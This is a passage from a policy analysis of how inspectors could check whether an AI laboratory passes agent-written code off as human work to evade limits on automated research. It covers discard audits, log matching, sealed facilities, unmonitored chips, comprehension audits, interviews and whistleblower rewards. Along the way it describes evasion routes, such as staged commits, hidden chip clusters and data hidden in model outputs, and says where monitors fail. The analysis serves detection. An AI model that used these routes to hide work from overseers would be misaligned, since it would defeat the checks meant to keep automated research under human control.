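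The result depends mostly on the discard figure, which the laboratory supplies. If the laboratory had discarded 1.5 million lines, the remainder would be 0.2 million and the upper limit would fall to 33 per cent. Each 100,000 lines the laboratory adds to the discard figure lowers the limit by about 17 percentage points.

Outside evidence doesn't establish a normal discard rate for agent-written code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. In its September 2026 data, 59.4 per cent of the lines that agents produced survived into a commit, compared with 44.3 per cent in the April data, which covered far fewer projects. The makers of Git AI say that agents generate about four lines for every line that reaches production in well-prepared projects,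 and 50 or more in poorly documented ones. They sell a tool for reducing this waste, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

Applied to the example, these rates give the following results.

| Discard rate | Lines discarded | Unexplained lines | Upper limit on agents' share of human-attributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.6% (open source, September) | 0.81 million | 0.89 million | 100% |
| 55.7% (open source, April) | 1.11 million | 0.59 million | 98% |
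| 60% (the laboratory's figure) | 1.20 million | 0.50 million | 83% |
| 75% (four lines generated per line used) | 1.50 million | 0.20 million | 33% |
| 98% (50 lines generated per line used) | 1.96 million | −0.26 million | Impossible |

In the last row, fewer lines survive than the laboratory declared as agent work, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. In the first row, there are more unexplained lines than lines of human-attributed code, so the laboratory must either discard more than open-source programmers do or keep some agent code elsewhere.

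Baumann and colleagues probably overestimate how much agent-written code survives, because the recording tool never saves a session when the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. An honest laboratory could easily discard more code than their rate implies. An inspector who used that rate as a standard would be unfair to laboratories whose agents try many ideas that fail.

### Auditing the discards

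Every line that a laboratory claims to have discarded should appear in a session log but not in the committed code. Inspectors can test this by picking discarded passages at random and searching for them in everything the laboratory committed.

Baumann and colleagues ran a small version of this test on their own data. They examined 100 cases in which a developer had apparently deleted an agent's code. In 92, the code did not reappear in the commit. In four it reappeared with few changes, and in another four the committed code somewhat resembled the agent's draft. The developers were not hiding anything, so inspectors should expect up to about 8 per cent of honest discards to look doubtful.

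Checking claimed discards against the repository would easily catch a large lie. If a laboratory claimed 1.5 million discarded lines but had discarded only 1.2 million, one in five of the claimed discards would be in the repository. An inspector who checked 20 randomly chosen passages from the claimed discards would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one there. Because honestly reported discards sometimes reappear in the repository, the inspector would need a larger sample to show that the rate was abnormal. Measuring a rate of about 8 per cent to within one percentage point would take roughly 2,800 passages.

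The search has to allow for editing, because a program that looks for identical lines will count an agent's whole function as discarded if an engineer changes a word in every line. Inspectors also need to define "generated". In the September data, about 8 per cent of the agents' output was lines that they later rewrote themselves. If a laboratory left such lines out of its total but included them in its discards, it would understate the remainder in the example by about 0.16 million lines, or 27 percentage points.

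The laboratory should also have to lock its logs before it knows what the inspectors will ask. It could send them a cryptographic fingerprint of each session log every day, so that they could detect it if the laboratory later moved lines from one category to another. Inspectors could then track the discard rate over time. A rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the month that a cap took effect would need an explanation, though a new model or a more ambitious project could also cause it.

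Token counts provide a rough cross-check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the controls that large AI vendors already operate and found that four of them record the tokens used by each request. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found a median of 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines. At that rate, 0.3 million lines declared as agent-written would account for about 8 billion tokens, so a laboratory whose records showed 30 billion would need to explain the difference. But developers who wrote all their own code still used about half as many tokens per line, because they asked agents to explain code or find bugs. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that agents wrote what the developers committed.

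### Matching committed text against session logs

The accounting check gives only a total. To find out which lines came from an agent, inspectors have to search the session logs for the text of the human-attributed code.

Anthropic already sells a tool that compares merged code with Claude Code sessions, for companies that want to measure how much they benefit from the agent. When a team merges a pull request, the tool looks for sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It then compares the added lines with what the agent wrote, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, and skipping very short lines and files that other programs generated. The matching doesn't use the author's name. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports that 70 to 90 per cent of code "across teams" is now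 written with the agent's help.

This kind of matching works equally well on pasted and re-typed code, and it works on staged code if inspectors compare the finished file instead of each commit. Edited code is harder to match. Anthropic's tool doesn't credit the agent with code that a developer has changed by more than 20 per cent. If it applied that limit to the forty-line change in the earlier example as a whole, the agent would get no credit once a developer altered nine lines. Anthropic describes its figures as deliberately conservative, which is reasonable for a tool meant to show that the product is worth its price. An inspector would want to count the other 31 lines and search for code with the same structure but different variable names.

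Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* counts every line in a commit as "non-AI" unless Cursor recorded its own AI writing it. In the documentation's example, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from completions and 40 from an agent, so Cursor counts the other 30 as non-AI. The figure would be the same if a developer had re-typed those 30 lines from another company's agent. The accounting check has the opposite bias, because it counts every unexplained agent line as part of human-attributed code.

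Matching and accounting together give a range. If matching finds agent text in 0.2 million of 0.6 million human-attributed lines, and accounting puts the maximum at 0.5 million, agents wrote between 33 and 83 per cent of the human-attributed lines.

Code that a human wrote can also match a model's logs. Suppose an engineer writes a function by hand and asks an agent to check it, and the agent returns the whole function with one correction. The session log then contains the engineer's own code as the agent's output. To account for this, Baumann and colleagues replay every edit in a session in order and record whether each line was in the file before the agent acted or the agent added it. Inspectors would also have to search the engineer's request, in case the engineer had pasted the function there.

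Two programmers may well independently write the same line to set a learning rate, but they are very unlikely to write the same thirty lines with the same names and comments. An inspector should therefore give far more weight to one long match than to many short ones.

### Checking the logs without revealing the code

No laboratory would willingly give a foreign government its training code and its agents' full output. Inspectors could compare fingerprints of individual lines instead of the text, but this would find only identical lines, because approximate matching needs the text itself.

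One solution is for the laboratory to send its session logs and code to a sealed facility that neither side controls alone. A program that both sides had approved would compare them there and report only a result, such as "38 of these 40 lines match". Inspectors would hold fingerprints of the original records, so they could tell if the laboratory had sent altered ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for equipment that could collect those fingerprints. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the traffic and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick records at random, and the laboratory would have to produce the originals for checking in a secure facility. If the laboratory had misreported one record in a thousand,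 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

Nobody has yet built the full device, and it would only partly suit this purpose. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for traffic between a model and its outside customers, so it would miss code that an agent running inside the data centre saves to a repository in the same building. The laboratory could also hide information in small variations between valid model outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, about 40 megabits a second could leave undetected. At that rate, half a million lines of code, at 40 characters each, would take four seconds to send.

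Inspectors also need to know that the model really produced the logged outputs. *DiFR* (2025) describes testing this by rerunning a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model. Models normally choose among likely words at random, but if both runs use the same random numbers, the laboratory has almost no freedom to substitute a different answer. Other methods compare the model's internal calculations, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some of these show only that the model could have processed a given text. Under those methods, a dishonest laboratory could replace an agent's code with something harmless and compute matching records afterwards.

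Rerunning requests can expose false entries in a log, but it can't reveal entries that the laboratory left out.

### Who designed the experiments

Inspectors can check the dates in a faked commit history against experiment records. They can also compare those records with the working hours of the people credited with the experiments.

Suppose the records credit one researcher with 400 runs in a month of 160 working hours, an average of 24 minutes each. That pace can be plausible, because one script can start dozens of runs that differ only in a setting such as the learning rate. If the 400 runs were 20 designs with 20 settings each, the researcher had eight hours for each design, which is reasonable. But 400 different designs, each with its own code changes, would leave only 24 minutes to plan, code and analyze each one.

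The timing of experiments can also suggest that an agent wrote the code. An agent can read a result at 3 a.m. and start a redesigned experiment five minutes later, every night for a month. Scheduling software can also start jobs at any hour, so inspectors should look for new code that was written in response to a result while its supposed author was asleep.

Operators can keep excellent records of autonomous research if they want to. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that commits its plans before it runs experiments. It also logs every instruction from a person and saves each model call with the request, response and cost. The agent can add to this record but not rewrite it. An inspector could use the record to see at once who chose the question. A rule could also require people to commit a dated plan before each experiment that names whoever designed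 the experiment. To hide an agent's role, a laboratory would then have to invent a false plan before it knew the result.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several company-wide measures that could support these checks, including the number of researchers, the division of computing power between activities, and how researchers spend their time, as tracked by software. As agents take over research, more computing power will probably go to running models for the company's own staff. If a laboratory reported that agents' share of its work had halved while the computing power for this internal use stayed the same, inspectors would want to know what the agents were doing.

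Time records could also be compared with code. Suppose the laboratory in the example has 100 engineers, who each work 520 hours in the quarter and spend a fifth of that time writing code. They would have written the 0.6 million human-attributed lines in 10,400 hours, or about 58 lines an hour. If agents actually wrote 0.5 million of those lines, the engineers wrote about 10 an hour. Programmers' output varies enormously, so neither rate proves anything by itself. It is more useful to compare the apparent rate with the same laboratory's rate before it had agents.

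Chan and colleagues designed their measures for companies that want to understand their own work. A laboratory that falsifies commits could also falsify timesheets, so these figures are more reliable when they come from device monitoring or from computing records that the laboratory doesn't control.

### Which of Scher's 28 mechanisms bear on authorship

Scher's catalogue groups 28 mechanisms by target. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 apply to declared organisations, five are for checking how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Most of them test whether banned research took place but don't identify who did it. The following are the most useful for an authorship rule.

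| Mechanism | Possible use for authorship | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted code review | Compare code with session logs, experiment logs and research documents | Someone must ensure that every file gets reviewed and that nobody tricks the reviewer |
| Record-keeping and disclosure on request | Supply meeting notes, code changes and computing records for comparison | The laboratory writes the records |
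| Signed ledger of code | Fix what the code was on each date | Doesn't identify the author |
| Registered research plans | Name the designer before the experiment runs | The plan may credit the wrong designer |
| Monitoring of model use | Preserve what agents were asked and what they wrote | Covers only monitored chips |
| Only approved models on chips | Prevent capable agents from doing the work at all | Testing what a model can't do is unreliable |

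AI-assisted code review would add little if the reviewer saw only the code, for the same reasons that detectors do poorly on commits without signatures. Scher suggests that the review could also cover experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings relevant to compliance. If the AI reviewer also had session logs, it could compare them with the code without showing the code to inspectors.

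A signed ledger records the laboratory's code at regular intervals so that nobody can change the history later. It would be especially useful against staged editing, because inspectors could compare when each piece arrived with when the finished code appeared in the session log.

Inference monitoring, or monitoring what models are asked and what they produce, provides the most direct evidence. Scher proposes using it to detect banned research, with automatic classifiers that read requests, outputs and the agent's actions. He warns that users or models might disguise the work to fool the classifiers. Enforcing an authorship rule would take less judgement, because inspectors would only have to keep the outputs and search them for code that later appears under a person's name.

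The logs have to be kept long enough for that search. Ansari's review of vendors' documentation found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Some customers can arrange for no retention, and Anthropic's matching tool doesn't work for organisations that have done so. An inspector who came every three months would find that most 30-day logs had expired. A limit on automated research would have to set its own retention period, and the laboratory would have to apply it to unreleased models too.

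Ansari judged that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 controls in the review, but the review found none adequate against a highly capable state that operated the models itself. If a state directed the laboratory, inspectors could trust the logs only to the extent that they had access to the chips.

### Chips that nobody monitors

If agents write code on chips that nobody monitors, there are no logs to compare it with. Suppose the laboratory in the example had generated the 0.5 million hidden lines on such chips. Its official logs would show 1.5 million lines generated, 0.3 million declared and 1.2 million discarded, leaving a remainder of zero. An audit of the discards would find nothing wrong, and none of the 0.6 million human-attributed lines would match the logs.

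*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Log matching is part of the first task and depends on the second. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, because they are concerned with the training and mass use of the most powerful models.

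Agents need few chips to write code. At 2.7 million tokens per 100 lines, half a million lines would take 13.5 billion tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 78 days, less than a quarter of a year. This estimate is very rough. It may be too low because the most capable models need several chips just to hold them, and a laboratory's problems may take more tokens than open-source ones. However, most of an agent's tokens are text that it reads, which takes less computing than text that it writes. Even if the estimate is 50 times too low, 50 chips, which would fit in a small room, could write the code in the same time.

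Existing proposals would probably miss a group of 50 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that could supply the figures by multiplying a chip's peak speed by its average utilisation, the seconds it was active and the number of chips. This can work for a large training run, which uses a substantial part of a data centre. But in a data centre with 10,000 chips, 50 chips are 0.5 per cent of the total, so a small error in average utilisation would conceal them.

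Measuring electricity is even less precise. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing a data centre's owner could hide from inspectors who measure its power use. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the declared capacity. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, reduced this to 0.059 times, or the work of 590 chips in a data centre with 10,000.

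Chips outside declared data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. An engineer might also use another company's agent through a personal account, and inspectors would then need that company's cooperation to see the logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods* notes a similar problem with customers who split their work among several cloud providers, and recommends that the providers share information.

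A laboratory using this method would lose some of the benefit of cheating. It would have to either use a weaker model or copy its best one onto chips outside its own security controls, which risks theft and would probably be a serious breach in itself. It would still need large, monitored clusters to test ideas at scale, since many methods that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. The code would therefore appear in the experiment records even though no log showed an agent writing it.

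Inspectors could look for that pattern across a team. If the team's monitored use of agents fell by 80 per cent when a cap took effect, but it kept committing code and starting experiments at the same rate, either its members had become much faster or some of the work was coming from somewhere else.

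## What the people involved can reveal

Even if agents write code on chips that nobody monitors, the engineer named as its author knows they didn't write it. The manager who asked for the arrangement also knows, and the colleague who approved the change may know too. Inspectors can question these people, ask them to sign statements, or reward them for coming forward.

The number of people who know depends on how much work the laboratory disguises. If one engineer can believably commit ten extra changes a month, hiding 1,000 changes a month takes about 100 engineers, not counting their managers.

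### Asking the author to explain the code

An author should be able to explain their own work. The most detailed plan for testing this is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026. The paper addresses a different worry, that staff at AI companies no longer understand what their agents build, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

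Under the proposal, expert outside auditors would work inside a company for months and follow its research. They would pick a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method. A single contribution might include hundreds of commits. The auditors would study the code and records without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice, which might last 90 minutes. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. The auditors would ask what the code does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed, and follow up on the answers.

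To pass, the team would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process that produced it, and to know the results well. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often no one in the industry can. At least one person would have to answer each question adequately. A gap in a less important area would lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it, while one critical gap could cause the team to fail. The company would then have to pause every release that depends on the work until its staff could show that they understood it. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions, but the company could not discipline the individuals.

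An invented example in the proposal shows why follow-up questions matter. A team's software tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader describes the design well and says that the software ignores runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody present knows whether one ever has, and the team fails the audit.

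The proposal also estimates how many audits a company would need. If a quarter of its contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody has tried the audits yet. The proposed pilot would run at least 22 over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. One aim is to test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 per cent of the time. If the pilot found no gaps in staff's understanding of their work, that could mean either that there were none or that the audits were bad at finding them.

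### What a pass or a failure shows

These audits measure understanding, which is only loosely related to authorship. The engineer in the opening example could study the agent's forty lines for an hour and answer most questions about them. An engineer who wrote a function in March may have forgotten the details by September. Another may have used an agent lawfully, within the cap and with its signature intact, and never read the code closely. The proposal cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well.

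Suppose agents secretly wrote half of a laboratory's human-attributed changes, and that 95 per cent of genuine authors would pass an audit, as would 80 per cent of engineers who had studied an agent's code. Of every 100 changes audited, 12.5 would fail on average, and agents would have written 10 of those. Agents would also have written 40 of the 87.5 that passed, or 46 per cent, so a pass would barely change the inspector's initial estimate of 50 per cent. These pass rates are guesses, and a pilot could measure the real ones only if it included some changes of known authorship.

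Failures might also be common at honest laboratories. The proposal's study of open-source AI projects found that the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the others.

To test authorship, inspectors would have to change the audit. Letting anyone on the team answer makes sense if the aim is to check that somebody understands the work, but it also lets a knowledgeable colleague cover for a false author. Inspectors would need to question the named author alone and focus on how the work happened. The engineer with the five staged commits could probably explain how the background loading works, but would find it harder to say which settings they had tried on Wednesday, because the experiment list shows no such jobs. The inspectors could then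 put the same questions separately to the colleague who approved the change.

An engineer who is evading the limits can rehearse an account of how the code was written, just as they can rehearse an explanation of the code, and a capable agent could write the script. But the account has to match records the engineer may not have seen and hold up under unexpected questions.

### When a rule should demand understanding

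Some limits exist so that people can notice when AI systems do something dangerous. These limits would work better if they required people to understand the code rather than to write it. The SAFE draft's "meaningful human oversight" is an example, and an audit would let inspectors judge whether the oversight was meaningful. Re-committing an agent's code under an engineer's name would then gain a laboratory very little, because the engineer would fail the audit without studying the code, and studying it well enough to pass would accomplish most of what the rule requires.

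Operators of US nuclear power plants take licensing examinations, which the proposal mentions as a precedent for examining people as well as the systems they run. But the principles of a nuclear plant are well understood, which is often not true of the systems AI researchers work with.

Requiring people to understand each change works less well if the purpose is to slow research down. A company with 1,000 engineers, each able to understand one agent-written change every working day, could meet that requirement for about 20,000 changes a month, which might be much faster than the legislators intended. A rule meant to slow research also needs a limit on the agents' share of the work or on computing power, so inspectors would again have to find out who did what.

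### Interviews and signed statements

Inspectors can also ask staff whether the people named on the commits wrote the code. Scher points out that the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on closely related ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work.

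Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 500 engineers have committed agents' code under their own names, and inspectors interview 30 engineers at random. The inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 50. But if each of the 50 has only a one in ten chance of admitting it when interviewed, the chance of hearing an admission is about 26 per cent. Inspectors would improve their odds by choosing engineers whose commits conflict with other records and by promising leniency.

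The draft agreement lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. This protection is reasonable if a company is cheating on its own, but if the state ordered the cheating, the researcher would be answering in front of officials who had demanded silence. Lie detectors are unlikely to help much. US intelligence agencies use them on their own staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

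Signed statements require fewer resources. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, saying that no banned research is under way. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Under a rule on code authorship, the employees could state that people wrote the code committed under human names in their division.

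Scher thinks signed statements would not stop a highly competent adversary. A laboratory could choose five people who knew nothing, so inspectors should choose the signatories themselves from engineers who have recently committed training code. Someone who had kept quiet would at least have to decide whether to lie in writing. If an engineer refused to sign, inspectors would also have a reason to ask why.

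### Paying people to come forward

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known reward scheme. If original information from a person or group leads to successful enforcement with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. According to Scher, it has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives very different totals for earlier years, $600 million for 2023 and $255 million for 2024. The outlet later reported that awards for fiscal year 2026 had passed $88 million by August. An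 engineer deciding whether to risk a career could not be sure of a large payment.

The SEC's whistleblower scheme still pays people who took part in the wrongdoing, though it may pay them less. In 2025 it reduced four awards for this reason and eight because the person had waited too long to report. This matters for re-committing because almost everyone with direct knowledge of a false commit will have helped to make it, so a scheme that excluded participants would exclude the best witnesses.

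The second is that whistleblowers' rewards come from the sanctions a regulator collects. In one 2025 case, the whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved the SEC's staff a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. If a regulator fined a company $100 million for breaking a cap, an informant could receive $10 million to $30 million. A government that broke a treaty would probably pay no fine, so the treaty's members would have to set up a reward fund in advance.

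Informants need protection as well as money. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, cancel any non-disclosure terms that prevented reporting, offer anonymous channels, and give asylum to informants and their families. It covers people who report falsified declarations, which would include false declarations of authorship.

An engineer who uses a small group of hidden chips could also tell inspectors where they are. Such a tip is easy to check, unlike most of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received.

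### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, and the people act independently. One person keeps the secret with a chance of 1 − *p*, two people with a chance of (1 − *p*)², and *n* people with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who knows independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one of them does is about 87 per cent with 200 people and about 10 per cent with ten. Ross warns in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. A laboratory only slightly over its cap might manage with such a group.

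The 1 per cent is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to estimate the real figure from three exposed secrets: PRISM, a US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to the yearly chance that any one person would expose it. The last column below applies his estimates to 200 people.

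| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Yearly chance per person | Chance that 200 people expose a secret in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% | 4.8% |

All three results are far below 87 per cent. Grimes meant them to be low, because he wanted to show that even very discreet people could not keep a faked moon landing secret, which he assumed would involve 411,000 people. At his lowest rate, the secret would almost certainly come out within four years.

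Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's estimates are unreliable. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. Counting too many people makes the estimated chance that each one will expose the secret too low. Grimes notes that 28 FBI analysts specialised in the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, his method would give each a 0.44 per cent chance of exposing the secret in a year, and 200 such people would together have a 58 per cent chance.

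Hagen's other main objection points the opposite way. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so a sample of exposed ones makes people look less discreet than they are. The three cases also have little in common. The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest, and one reader commented on the journal's website that no general figure could come from such a small and scattered sample.

In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, another reader, nmrqip (2016), found an error in how Grimes treated groups that shrink as members die. In his curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point, and the error doesn't affect groups of constant size. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk year by year instead. At a laboratory, the number of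 people who know would probably grow, since engineers who leave still know what they did. If 200 engineers took part and 30 left and were replaced each year, 290 people would know after three years.

A leak also doesn't always lead to action. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years before anything changed. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. In both cases the information reached people who could have acted on it but didn't. An inspectorate has an advantage because its job is to act on such information.

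Hagen also points out that many secrets need to last only until the plan has worked. If each of 200 people has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing a secret, the chance that it comes out within six months is about 63 per cent. A laboratory that needed only six months of extra speed would therefore have a better than one in three chance of avoiding exposure for that long.

### Why people do not act independently

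The formula treats each engineer's decision as independent, but engineers at one laboratory share managers, pay schemes and opinions about whether the limit is fair. If they all think the limit is foolish, or have all just seen a colleague fired for complaining, they may all stay silent.

Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to have a loyal staff, in which nobody would ever talk, or an unhappy one, in which each person has a 2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 200 people exposes the secret within a year is about 49 per cent, because someone on an unhappy staff would almost certainly talk and nobody on a loyal one would. Adding another 200 people would hardly change the result. Inspectors who relied on the 87 per cent figure would be much too confident that someone would talk.

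Shared circumstances can also help inspectors, because one person's report makes it easier for others to confirm it. People sometimes report together, and in 2025 the SEC awarded about $12 million to one group of joint whistleblowers and more than $4.5 million to another that had exposed its employer's misrepresentations about an investment project.

The chance of speaking also depends on what a person stands to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Lawmakers can change both the losses and the gains, so the yearly chance that someone speaks depends partly on the rules.

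### Companies and states

A company that cheats without its government's knowledge has a secret that its staff can easily reveal. Its engineers can resign, join a competitor, hire a lawyer or talk to a journalist, and their government has a reason to protect and pay those who come forward. The company can sue them or withhold shares, but it can't imprison them. It also has to tell new staff about the arrangement before it knows how they will react.

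A state can make it much riskier for people to speak out. It can classify the arrangement, prosecute anyone who reveals it, stop engineers from travelling and put pressure on their families. It can also tell each person only what they need to know. The engineers might believe they were protecting trade secrets, while a few officials knew the names were meant to deceive foreign inspectors. These measures don't always work. Snowden revealed PRISM despite severe penalties. But all three of Grimes's cases involved US government bodies, in a country where newspapers could print the story, so they are a poor guide to secrecy in a state that controls its press.

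North Korea's undeclared plutonium is a better comparison. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection there because of intelligence it had received. Their account gives no sign that the programme's staff went to the inspectors. Insiders may have played some part, since intelligence can come from human sources, but the inspectors depended on other governments for the evidence.

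Making plutonium also takes reactors and processing plants, which satellites can photograph, whereas an engineer can put their name on an agent's code without doing anything a satellite could detect. If a state ordered the practice and kept its engineers quiet, foreign inspectors would have to rely on whatever records they had secured beforehand.

Even a good tip might not lead to an inspection. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if its executive council agreed unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

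Scher suggests that leaders could publicly tell their citizens to report violations, including those a superior has ordered. In 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. An order like that would give an engineer some protection against a manager or ministry acting alone, but very little if the leader who gave it had also approved the cheating.

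## How much research speed the concealment costs

Hiding an agent's work uses up some of the time the agent saved. A laboratory that hides a few small changes loses little time, but one that tries to hide everything its agents write could lose most of the benefit, or find that its staff can't believably claim so much code. The loss slows research only if staff time is what limits it, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

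### Relay time on a single change

Suppose the forty-line change in the opening example would have taken the engineer five hours without an agent. The engineer still has to spend half an hour of that choosing the problem and judging the result. The agent does the other four and a half hours' work 20 times faster, in 13.5 minutes. The whole job then takes 43.5 minutes instead of 300, which is about 6.9 times faster.

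Relay time comes on top. The inputs above are illustrations, and so are the relay times in this table.

| What the engineer does to hide the agent's part | Relay time | Whole job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 6.9 |
| Copies the code and writes a short message | 3 minutes | 46.5 minutes | 6.5 |
| Re-types the forty lines | 6.5 minutes | 50 minutes | 6.0 |
| Stages five commits | 15 minutes | 58.5 minutes | 5.1 |
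| Stages them and checks the story against test and experiment records | 30 minutes | 73.5 minutes | 4.1 |
| Does all that and studies the code for an hour, ready for questions | 90 minutes | 133.5 minutes | 2.2 |

In general, let *f* be the share of the work that agents can do, *s* the number of times faster they do it, and *c* the relay time as a fraction of the time the whole job used to take. The part left to people takes 1 − *f* of the old time, and the agents' part takes *f*/*s*, so

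speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* + *c*)

In the example, *f* is 0.9 and *s* is 20. Copying gives a *c* of 0.01, and the method in the last row gives 0.3. The gain disappears when *c* reaches 0.855, or more than four hours of relaying on a five-hour job. None of the methods in the table comes near that for a small change.

Without *c*, the formula is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says when only some parts of a process get faster, the slow parts increasingly limit its overall speed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI research in one of several sketches of how automation might go. In that sketch, agents write the code and run the experiments, but progress still depends on people to think up new research programmes. Relay time lengthens the part of the process that depends on people.

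Concealment also reduces the speed-up more as agents improve. If agents could do 99 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the speed-up would be about 50 without relay time and 8.3 with *c* at 0.1. At that value of *c*, the speed-up could never exceed 10, however much the agents improved, because relaying would still take a tenth of the old time.

The formula assumes that the engineer waits while the agent works. An engineer who did something else during those 13.5 minutes would spend only 30 minutes on the job, a tenth of the old time. Another 30 minutes of relaying would halve that engineer's output, a larger loss than the fall in speed-up from 6.9 to 4.1 in the table. A cap would reduce the loss, because the laboratory could commit some agent work openly. If agents did 90 per cent of the work under a 20 per cent cap, the laboratory would have to relabel 78 per cent of the agents' work,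 so *c* would be 0.078 instead of 0.1 and the speed-up would be 4.5 instead of 4.1.

### Gains that companies have measured

A speed-up of 6.9 is far more than anyone has measured across an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on their use of commercial AI tools. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used the tools and kept rising with practice, but the firm approached its target only in the tenth month, April 2026.

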